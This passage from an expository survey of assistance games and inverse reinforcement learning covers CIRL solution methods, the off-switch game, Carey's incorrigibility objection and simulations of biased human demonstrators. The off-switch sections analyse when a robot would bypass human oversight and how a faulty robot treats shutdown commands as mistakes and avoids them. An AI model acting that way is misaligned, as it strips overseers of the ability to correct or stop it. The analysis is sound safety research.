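The human knows θ, so the human's best action follows directly from the robot's plan. The value of each human action is

Q_H(s, a_H, σ) = Σ_s′ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) × α_v(a_H)(s′)

and the value of the plan is

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ × max over a_H of Q_H(s, a_H, σ)

For the robot's replies above and θ = 0.49, the three human actions have totals of 46.92, 45.08 and 51. The method keeps the action with the highest total, 51, and skips every rule that prescribes a different one for this θ. This reduces the number of options per step from |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| to |A_R|, which is 3 in the example. Malik and colleagues prove that the policy is still optimal. In a cooking task with three possible recipes, the computing time fell from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds.

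The same change lets the human make mistakes. Instead of taking the maximum, the method can average over the human's actions, weighted by any human model that depends on the Q-values:

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ × Σ π_H(a_H | Q_H) × Q_H(s, a_H, σ)

A Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 and θ = 0.49 makes one of each about 98% of the time. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) had already solved the game for a Boltzmann human in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, and the new update extends the solution to other models of human choice.

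The method still can't model a short-sighted person, because the Q-values alone don't determine what that person does. The Q-values also depend on the robot's plan, so even an error-prone human has to know how the robot will respond. Planning in POMDPs is hard in general, as Fisac and colleagues note, so large games can still be too hard to solve.

### When the players use different codes

A game can have several equilibria, and the players may not settle on the same one. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Matching the colours seems natural, but the opposite code works just as well if both players use it.

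The paperclips game has such a reversed code too. If the human makes two paperclips to ask for staples and the robot responds by making 90 staples, the total at θ = 0.1 is 2 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.9 = 81.2, slightly less than the 82.8 from the usual code. Neither player can do better by switching codes alone. If the human uses the usual code and the robot the reversed one, the human makes two staples, the robot makes 90 paperclips, and the total is only 10.8.

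Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this coordination problem to future work, and acknowledged that nobody can program both players to follow an agreed policy. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), studies a related game in which the human is still learning which option is best. Strategies that treat the human's actions purely as messages can be optimal in that game, but they can perform arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the messages wrongly.

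Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on focal points, solutions that stand out to everyone, such as matching the colours. This requires the same solutions to be obvious to the robot and to people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, propose deriving the code from how people would act if they worked alone.

In their example, a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. One target shape needs both remaining blocks beside the stack. The other needs one block beside it and one on top. The human wants the first shape and puts a block beside the stack. An IRL robot reasons that someone who wants the first shape has to do this, while someone who wants the second could start with either block and would do this half the time. The odds of the first shape therefore only double. If b was its probability beforehand, the new probability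 is at most

2b / (1 + b)

however rational the robot takes the human to be. If b was 20%, it rises to 33%, and the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. Starting on top would only convince the robot that the human wants the second shape. The human has no way to get the first shape built.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot imagine a human who expects to work with a slightly error-prone IRL robot. If that human wanted the second shape, they would do better to start on top, because this leaves the IRL robot less uncertain. A block beside the stack is therefore a clear sign of the first shape. They prove that this single round of reasoning produces an optimal policy pair whenever it gives each goal its own signals and sending them doesn't reduce the reward. The paperclips game doesn't meet these conditions, because three actions cannot distinguish between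 all possible values of θ.

One objection is that people may not be trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot at least responds more to what people do, so a person can obtain either shape. This gives people more control, but someone who wants the second shape and starts beside the stack without thinking about the robot will get the first. The IRL robot, starting from 20%, would have built the second.

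### Learning to work together

The players could also learn a code through repeated play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for this. In each of T rounds, the human sees a new preference θ and acts, the assistant replies, and both see the reward. The preferences can follow any sequence that doesn't depend on what the players do.

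Finding the best pair of policies is hard because there are so many. An assistant's policy is a list with one reply for each human action, so with 20 human actions and 20 replies there are 20²⁰ (about 10²⁶) possible lists. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use the fact that the human needs only one good entry for each preference. Adding an entry to a list therefore helps no more than adding it to a shorter part of that list. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and efficient algorithms can maximise them approximately.

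The human's algorithm uses this to calculate a good pair of policies and rarely changes its own policy. The assistant's algorithm learns by trial and error how to reply, and adjusts after each change. Over time, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from this benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing new policies, the total grows roughly as √T, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 1 − 1/e in all such games unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems that most experts believe to be different, are the same.

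These guarantees do not solve the original inference problem, because the assistant sees the reward after each round and the robot in CIRL does not. The theorems also cover only humans who follow a particular algorithm.

### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot that shares the human's reward has a reason to let the human stop it. The robot is considering an action whose value U the human knows and the robot does not. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

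Suppose the action is worth +4 or −2 with equal odds. Acting at once is worth ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1 on average. If the human never makes a mistake, waiting is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, because the human blocks the action whenever it is bad. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

½ × 4 × (1 − e) + ½ × (−2) × e = 2 − 3e

This is more than 1 only if e is below 1/3, so a robot that estimates the human's error rate at 40% will bypass the switch. If the human actually errs 10% of the time, bypassing the switch yields 0.7 less on average than waiting, which would have been worth 1.7.

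The limit on e also depends on the robot's confidence. If the robot believes the action is good with probability p, waiting beats acting only when e is below (1 − p)/(1 + p). This limit is 33% at p = 0.5, 5% at p = 0.9 and 0.5% at p = 0.99. It reaches zero at p = 1, so a robot that is certain the action is good will not wait for a human who ever makes mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove general results for both extremes. With a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of U has a reason to bypass the human unless the human is rational. They also consider a Boltzmann human. In the example, such a human is less likely to block the good action than to allow the bad one, because more is at stake with the good action. Waiting is best if β is above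 about 0.21.

When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ is the rate at which that probability rises with U. A correction is a human decision against the robot's best guess. The second term is the robot's expected loss if corrections were random. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and the human's decisions depend more on the action's value.

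A robot is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a toddler as its only passenger, which should not offer the child an off switch. Designers also cannot ensure good behaviour by making a robot as uncertain as possible. If the action is 99% likely to be good and the human errs 10% of the time, the expected value is 3.94 for acting and 3.56 for waiting. A robot that wrongly puts the probability at 50% will wait, which lowers the expected value by 0.38.

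The human model in these calculations can be wrong in less obvious ways. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) includes irrational humans who always choose the worse option. With such a human, e is 1 and waiting is worth −1. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider this unrealistic and instead model people with limited rationality. They also prove that a rational person can look irrational to the robot. Someone who has to choose between two options they cannot compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that mistakes this for carelessness will have less reason to defer.

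Even a perfectly rational human may lack information that the assistant has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues describe an assistant that writes code to delete files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but only the assistant knows which version the code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

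| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, so the robot cannot do better by acting without asking. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less often.

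### Carey's objection

The robot in the off-switch game waits because it assigns some probability to the action being bad. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if a programming error removes that possibility from the robot's calculations. He is concerned with corrigibility, which here means that a system accepts correction and shutdown and has no incentive to prevent them.

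In Carey's example, the human recommends actions and the robot decides whether to follow them. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal odds, so it is worth 2 or −50. A safe action is worth 1, and shutting down is worth 0. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty robot then values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever it believes about θ. If the human tells it to shut down, the robot treats the instruction as one of the human's rare mistakes.

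The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the loss of 50 in each lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% yield at most 2 each and add at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

The earlier theorems do not apply because they assume the robot draws correct conclusions about what the human wants. A wrong prior can do the same damage as the wrong sign. In the off-switch example, a robot whose prior rules out the value of −2 has p = 1 and will ignore any human who sometimes errs. Carey argues that an off switch is most necessary when other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on the designers getting the prior and the reward function right.

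One remedy is to make the robot obey shutdown commands automatically. The human can then recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the situations in which the command works if it can. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Giving it exactly the reward it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch lowers its reward, but not if avoiding the switch raises its reward even slightly.

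Carey also considers a proposal by Milli and others for detecting a wrong model. The robot obeys for a trial period, checks whether its model predicts the human's orders, and keeps obeying if the model fails to predict them. This would catch many errors, but not all. If the robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action, its predictions will look perfect, but it will then choose the bad one.

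He suggests instead a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL, so he objects to relying on uncertainty alone for safety, not to CIRL itself. A later analysis, *Human Control* (2023), proves that a CIRL system shuts down appropriately under four conditions. One is that the human never requests shutdown when it isn't needed, and another is that the system knows what the human has observed. The assistant that deletes files doesn't meet the latter condition because it doesn't know which version the computer runs.

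Other researchers have proposed making shutdown a separate goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of utilities is enough to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. Benavoli and colleagues would give shutdown instructions priority over any amount of task reward. In Carey's example, the robot would then obey even if it valued the risky action at 54. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this priority would be hard to learn from data about people's preferences, so designers would probably have to build it in.

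## Simulations in which the bias is known

In a simulation, researchers can measure how much harm a wrong human model does, because they choose both the true reward function and the simulated person's bias.

Chan, Critch and Dragan explain in *Human irrationality* (2021) that researchers could not run the same test on real people, because they cannot choose which biases a participant has and most people have several at once. Participants could report their own reward functions, but a bias may distort the reports too, and the researchers could not detect it. However, simulations cannot show whether people have a given bias, or whether it takes the form that the researcher programmed.

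### Doughnuts on the way to the café

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) simulates people walking across a grid to find somewhere to eat. The grid has two identical doughnut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. As in the gym example, the walkers discount hyperbolically, with weights of 1/(1 + kt). Sophisticated walkers, unlike naive ones, foresee their own changes of mind. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model can include temptation.

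Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 4 on arrival and −2 a step later, and the café is worth 0 on arrival and 5 a step later. The nearer doughnut shop is 5 steps away. The shortest route to the café takes 8 steps and passes the other doughnut shop.

- At the start, the café is worth 5/10 = 0.5 and the nearer doughnuts are worth 4/6 − 2/7 ≈ 0.38, so a naive walker sets out for the café.
- Five steps later, the second doughnut shop is one step away and worth 4/2 − 2/3 ≈ 1.33. The café is three steps away and worth 5/5 = 1, so the naive walker gives in.
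- A sophisticated walker takes a 10-step detour that avoids the doughnuts. At the start this is worth 5/12 ≈ 0.42, which still beats the nearer doughnut shop.

Someone who plans well and knows the area would not take the naive walker's route, because a doughnut lover would have stopped at the nearer shop and a café lover would have kept walking. An observer with a plain Boltzmann model can only conclude that the walker is very careless. An observer who considers naive discounting can infer a range for the café's later reward. With k = 1, that reward must be above 3.8, or the walker would not have set out for the café, and below 6.7, or the walker would have resisted the doughnuts. The doughnuts are worth only 2 in total, so the walker prefers the café despite having eaten doughnuts.

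Evans and colleagues infer all the unknowns together. Their observer starts with uniform priors over the restaurants' rewards, the walker's beliefs about which places are open, the discount parameter k, the amount of noise and the type of walker (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). A program simulates the walker's choices under each combination and weights the combination by the probability it gives the observed route.

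The resulting joint posterior shows how the explanations depend on each other. For example, if the noodle shop lies on the detour and is closed, the walker may have been avoiding temptation, or may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. In the posterior, a high reward for noodles is therefore correlated with a belief that the shop is open. If the walker knew it was closed, the route is not evidence for or against a preference for noodles.

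In another test, the observer sees three trips, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café, and a higher probability if its prior gives less weight to high noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgements. They showed 120 people one of the two routes, after earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. These people gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people saw a route without any earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned a false belief or a simple preference, such as liking one doughnut shop better than the other, more often than temptation. The model also ranked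 temptation lower in this case, because that explanation works only for a narrow range of rewards, such as 3.8 to 6.7 in the example above.

Fifty people also judged the set of three trips, and 27 of them (54%) thought the walker preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to confirm the model's 59%, but it suggests that many people do more than count meals. Agreement with human judges does not show that the model is accurate, however, and Evans and colleagues name finding another standard as a priority for future work.

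*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models people whose decisions combine a fast, automatic system with a slow, deliberate one. IRL that treats these people as rational can infer the wrong goals and so suggest interventions that leave them worse off. An algorithm adapted to include both systems infers their goals correctly.

### Changing one part of the Bellman equation

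Chan and colleagues wanted to compare many biases on equal terms. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = max over a of Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The value of a state, V, is the reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, averaged over the possible outcomes. A planner can solve the equation by starting with a guess for V and repeatedly updating it with the right side. Each bias changes one part of the equation.

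| Bias | Change to the equation | Effect of the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | An average weighted by exp(β × value) replaces the maximum | Choices are random at β = 0 and perfect as β grows |
| Illusion of control | Pⁿ, rescaled to sum to 1, replaces P | With a large n, the likeliest outcome seems certain; with n near 0, all possible outcomes seem equally likely |
| Optimism or pessimism | P is multiplied by exp(ω(r + γV)) and rescaled | Good outcomes seem likelier if ω is positive, bad ones if it is negative |
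| Prospect bias | Gains become log(1 + r) and losses become −c log(1 + \|r\|) | With a large c, the person mainly avoids losses |
| Extremal bias | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV replaces r + γV | With α near 1, only the best moment counts |
| Short-sighted discounting | A lower γ | At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts |
| Short horizon | Only h rounds of the calculation | Rewards more than h steps away have no effect |
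| Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V)/(1 + kV) replaces r + γV | With a larger k, the person favours the present more strongly |

If the noodle bar opens at random half the time, and arriving is worth 4 when it is open and 0 when it is closed, an optimistic worker with ω = 0.5 acts as if it were open 88% of the time.

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states and two actions per state. Each action could lead to either of two next states. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, giving 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the exact posterior, to avoid errors from an approximate algorithm. Chan and colleagues also used a five-by-five grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards, and a driving task in which a car merges into another lane.

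The main measure was log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function. An observer who considers all 64 candidates equally likely has a log loss of log 64 ≈ 4.2. Narrowing them down to eight equally likely candidates, including the true one, lowers it to 2.1. But an observer who becomes confident in a wrong answer and gives the true one a probability of 0.1% has a log loss of 6.9, which is worse than if they had ignored the behaviour.

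### When the observer assumes Boltzmann choice

When the observer assumed the Boltzmann model with β fixed at 10 and the person had a different bias, the observer sometimes did worse than if it had kept its prior. In both the random problems and the driving task, using the wrong model made far more difference than which bias the person had.

The icy grid shows how the mistake arises. One reward is close to the person and the other is farther away. Someone who plans no more than four steps ahead doesn't consider the distant reward, so they head for the near one even if the distant one is much larger. A Boltzmann chooser would do this only if the distant reward were not much better, so the observer, who assumes Boltzmann choice, wrongly infers that it isn't. More data of the same kind would make the observer more certain of this.

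Part of the harm may come from the high β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating β makes an observer overconfident. If a person's choice earns 1 unit less reward than the best option, the Boltzmann model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β) under the true reward function. This limit is 37% at β = 1 but only 0.005% at β = 10, so a single mistake can nearly rule out the true reward function. Underestimating β did much less harm in their simulations, and they recommend erring on that side.

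Ghosal and colleagues also tested whether a better choice of β could make up for leaving a bias out of the model. They gave simulated people tasks with known rewards, found the β that best fitted their behaviour, and then used it to infer unknown rewards. Compared with a default β of 1, this reduced regret for short-sighted people and for people with the extremal bias, but not for optimists. In many cases, regret was still well above that of an observer who knew the true bias.

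The best-fitting β stayed about the same across reward functions for short-sighted people. For optimists it varied, so a β from one task transferred poorly to another. The Boltzmann model could closely reproduce the behaviour of very short-sighted people (γ = 0.1), but it could do so about equally well with any of the candidate reward functions, so the observer could predict their behaviour without being able to infer what they wanted.

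These results seem at odds with the simulations by Hong and colleagues, in which the inferred reward got worse only gradually as the human model did. But Hong and colleagues measured the error in a single unknown number and related it to how much the person's behaviour differed from the model. Chan and colleagues included very strong biases, which can change behaviour a great deal, and used log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. An error that grows gradually can still become large if the model is far enough off.

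### The right bias with the wrong strength

An observer rarely knows exactly how short-sighted or optimistic someone is. Chan and colleagues therefore tested observers who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. In many cases, these observers still did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann choice.

An observer who assumed not exactly the right type of bias still did better than one who used the Boltzmann model. This was true when the simulated people ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps and the observer assumed that they discounted the future heavily, and also when they discounted heavily and the observer assumed a fixed horizon.

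This result is encouraging for anyone who writes a bias-aware model by hand, but the two kinds of short-sightedness are closely related. The test does not cover an observer who assumes the person is short-sighted when the person is optimistic. Each simulated person also had one main bias, whereas a real person's biases could partly cancel out or reinforce each other.

### Why a bias can reveal more than perfect choice

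Chan and colleagues found that, given enough data, an observer who knew a person's bias could learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. This was true for at least one setting of every bias except prospect bias. They had expected the rational person to be the easiest to learn from.

They explain this with mutual information, which measures how much the person's policy π reveals about the reward parameters θ:

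I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π)

H(θ) is the entropy of the observer's prior, and H(θ | π) is the average entropy that remains once the observer knows the policy. The difference is the largest possible average improvement in log loss over the prior. It is large when different rewards lead to different behaviour and zero when they all lead to the same behaviour, so acting informatively is a separate aim from acting well.

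In the driving task, a simulated driver tries to merge into a lane with slower traffic while keeping up its speed. The observer knows how many steps ahead the driver plans and must infer which of four possible weights the driver places on speed. An observer that learns nothing has a log loss of log 4 ≈ 1.386.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
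| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the other two cars in much the same way whatever the weight on speed, so the observer learns almost nothing about that weight. With a shorter horizon, a driver who cares enough about speed goes off the road to overtake the car in front, while one who cares less still merges. If two of the four candidate weights lead to overtaking, seeing which manoeuvre the driver makes gives the observer log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats of information on average. If only one does, the average is 0.562 nats. The measured information gains match these figures almost exactly.

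Optimism can distinguish candidate reward functions in the same way. At one place on the icy grid, a rational person steps away from a hole whichever reward is larger, while an optimist risks falling in and heads straight for the larger reward. The optimist's first step therefore shows which reward is larger.

In both examples, the informative behaviour is also bad behaviour, since it involves leaving the road or risking a fall. The comparison with rational people also uses the best setting for each bias. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference harder. One of the best results came from the illusion-of-control model with n = 0.1. At that setting, people treat likely and unlikely outcomes almost alike, which is nearly the opposite of an illusion of control. The simulations show that a bias can be informative, but not that people's actual biases are informative at their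 usual strength.

Chan and colleagues also prove that the difference can be as large as possible. The proof relies on the rate of a Boltzmann chooser's slips, which shows the size of a preference in a way that error-free choices cannot. But it assumes that the observer knows this rate exactly. With β = 1, the office worker slips about once in 22,000 lunches if noodles are better by 10 and once in 60,000 if they are better by 11. An observer would need to see more lunches than anyone eats in a lifetime to tell these rates apart.

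The size of a preference matters once the environment changes, as when the noodle bar moves. Chan and colleagues construct a problem in which planning for a range of new environments requires knowing the reward parameter exactly. An observer can infer the parameter exactly from Boltzmann behaviour in the old environment, but learns nothing about it from rational behaviour there.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a learner who is still finding out what they like and whose average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer who assumes that the learner's latest choice is the best one will do almost as well as the learner. But no method can guarantee that the observer will find out how much better that choice is than the others, because the learner's mistakes need not follow any pattern. If the learner instead settles into Boltzmann choice with a known β, the observer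 can estimate the differences in reward from how often the learner makes each choice.

### People who do not notice everything

Someone may also choose badly because they have overlooked part of the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant, and an observer may conclude that she prefers it.

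Rane and colleagues simulated walkers in mazes with blocks that had passable squares, called notches. Some walkers used the notches, and others treated each block as solid. One walker who overlooked the notches preferred a pink goal but could reach it in only one of three mazes, so it went to a yellow goal in the other two. An observer who inferred only the reward became confident that the walker preferred yellow. An observer who also inferred whether the walker had noticed the notches correctly chose pink. When walkers understood the notches, the two observers performed about equally well. Rane and colleagues then showed the routes to 100 people, whose judgements about rewards were much closer to the second observer's than to the first's.

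Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, study the reverse problem. They assume that the observer knows the reward function and has to infer what the person tends to overlook. Before setting off, a simulated driver chooses a set of objects C to pay attention to, with probability

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

V(C) is the reward the driver can actually expect from a plan that considers only the objects in C. |C| is the number of those objects and represents the effort of attending to them. H(C) is the bias, which adds a fixed weight for each object of a given kind. For example, a weight of −10 for ice makes the driver tend to ignore it. The driver then plans as if nothing outside C existed.

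The observer looks for the weights that make the recorded drives most probable, summing over all the sets the driver might have chosen. On a small grid, reaching the goal earned a reward of 100, hitting a traffic cone carried a penalty of 10 and hitting a parked car a penalty of 100. Ice carried no penalty but made the car slip sideways 40% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights and recorded 125 drives from each. They recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but the weight for parked cars less well. Overlooking a parked car loses so much reward that V(C) usually outweighs the bias, so the bias has little visible effect on the driving.

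They also tested whether ordinary IRL could describe an inattentive driver. They recorded 100 drives by a driver of this kind with a reward weight of −10 for ice. They gave the IRL model the true rewards and let it add bonuses for driving over ice and adjust the discount factor, β and the rate of purely random choices. Even the best fit didn't reproduce the driving. The inattentive driver crossed two ice patches between cones about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed the first but largely avoided the second. The fitted driver was also more erratic and sometimes didn't reach the goal.

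A likely reason is that a bonus makes a driver seek out ice, whereas the inattentive driver crosses it only because it is on the way. The fitted driver also plans for the risk of slipping, which the inattentive driver doesn't consider.

The failure depends on which rewards the model may use. If each action's reward is the logarithm of how often the driver takes it in that position, a maximum causal entropy chooser with β = 1 will make each move as often as the driver does. But such a reward function only records the driving, like the degenerate pairs of Armstrong and Mindermann. It could not predict the driving on a road with the ice in a different place, whereas the attention model could still make a prediction.

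To test the method on a larger scale, Banerjee and colleagues used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded road traffic. Calculating a new plan for every set of objects would take too long, so they used a pretrained driving program and hid all but one of the other vehicles from it. They simulated 215 drivers whose attention depended on how the other vehicles were moving, and reliably recovered each driver's weights from about 12 minutes of driving.

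The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, but the drivers under study were simulated and chose what to notice by the same rule the observer assumed. The result shows that the calculation is feasible in realistic traffic, but it doesn't test whether human attention works this way. Each driver also kept to one set of objects for a whole drive, whereas a real driver would notice a child stepping into the road. Banerjee and colleagues chose the possible biases in advance, but suggest learning them from behaviour where there is enough data.

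## Simulations in which the bias is learned from data

An observer who considers only a fixed list of biases can be badly wrong about what a person wants when that person's bias is not on the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who knows only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine that acted on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

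Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn from data how a person plans. They trained a neural network to plan as the person does, then used it to infer the reward from the person's behaviour.

### What the learner has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning the planner and the reward from behaviour alone, so Shah and colleagues add assumptions. They first assume that a person plans the same way in all sufficiently similar tasks. They admit that this assumption is strong, because people may have different biases in different tasks. It is also not enough, because a planner that minimises reward, paired with the negative of the true reward function, still fits the person's behaviour in all the tasks. They therefore also assume either that the observer knows the reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

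In the office worker example, known rewards help the observer separate habit from preference. Suppose the noodle bar once ran a stall beside the canteen, and the observer knows that both served the same meals, so neither was better. The worker still chose the canteen 88% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, this implies a habit bonus of 2 for the canteen. With the usual menus, the worker chooses the canteen on 80% of days, which gives log-odds of 1.39. Subtracting the bonus gives 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, so the noodles are better by 0.61. This assumes the habit is equally strong in both situations. If the bonus were only 1 on ordinary days, the canteen would be better by 0.39.

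### A planner that can run backwards

Most planners have more than one unknown parameter. Shah and colleagues use a value iteration network, which takes a map of walls and a map of rewards and returns the probability of each action in every square. It computes these probabilities by applying the Bellman update ten times.

Adjustable weights replace the real chances of ending up in each square, so training can produce a planner that, for example, underestimates the risk of slipping. The network is also differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would change the predicted actions. It can then adjust the weights alone, the rewards alone, or both to bring the predicted actions closer to the observed ones.

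Algorithm 1 needs some known rewards:

1. Train the planner on tasks in which the observer knows the reward.
2. Keep the planner fixed, and adjust the rewards in the other tasks until the predicted actions match the observed ones.

Algorithm 2 needs no known rewards, but assumes that the person is close to optimal:

1. Generate random tasks and calculate optimal behaviour in them.
2. Train the planner to imitate this optimal behaviour.
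3. Keep the planner fixed, and infer a first guess at the rewards in the person's tasks.
4. Adjust the planner and the rewards together, starting from these values.

Algorithm 2 would not detect the worker's habit. If it started from a Boltzmann planner with no habit bonus, it would fit the 80% by setting the canteen's reward 1.39 higher. This would reproduce the lunch choices exactly, so the last step would have no error to correct. That step can reveal a bias only if the starting planner cannot reproduce the behaviour with any rewards.

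### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had non-zero rewards and moves sometimes went sideways. They simulated six kinds of demonstrator:

- an optimal one
- a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter
- a short-sighted one
- an overconfident one, who thought the likeliest outcome of a move even likelier than it was
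- an underconfident one, who made the opposite mistake.

Each came in a noise-free version and a version with Boltzmann noise, for twelve in total. The observer received 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one grid. For Algorithm 1, 7,000 of them came with known rewards, and the observer had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 used 7,000 extra simulations of optimal behaviour to set its starting point.

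For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network on simulated optimal or Boltzmann behaviour and used it to infer rewards without adjusting it to the demonstrator. They scored each method by planning optimally with the inferred reward and measuring what fraction of the maximum possible true reward the resulting plan earned.

| Method | Noise-free demonstrators | Demonstrators with Boltzmann noise | All twelve |
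|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Algorithm 2 without the near-optimal start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

Algorithm 1 did almost ten points better than the Boltzmann assumption, but much of this gain came from learning whether the demonstrator was noisy. An observer who knew only this, and assumed Boltzmann choice for noisy demonstrators and optimality for the others, would have averaged 85.7%.

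Nearly all of Algorithm 1's remaining advantage came from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. It scored 98.5% on the naive one and 98.8% on the sophisticated one, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% for the Boltzmann assumption. Algorithm 2 scored 75.8% and 77.0%. Learning the bias therefore clearly helped only with these discounters, and only when using Algorithm 1, which requires known rewards.

The scoring may also hide some errors. Assuming optimality worked well for noise-free demonstrators, even when they were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because most of these demonstrators eventually reached the best square. An observer who identifies that square can score well by going there and staying, even if the rest of the inferred reward is wrong.

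### Good predictions with useless rewards

Without the near-optimal start, Algorithm 2 earned 2.6% of the possible reward. A variant that alternated between adjusting the planner and the rewards earned −3.9%. Shah and colleagues had expected the start to matter, because nothing else in Algorithm 2 rules out a planner that minimises reward.

Yet the version without the start was the best at predicting behaviour. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards the same and checked how often each method predicted the demonstrator's next action. For the optimal demonstrator, Algorithm 2 was right 72.4% of the time without the near-optimal start and 63.6% of the time with it. The version without the start predicted best for all twelve demonstrators. The exact planner predicted only 25.7% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, although its inferred reward earned 98.1% of the maximum. (Several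 actions are often equally good, which makes high accuracy difficult.)

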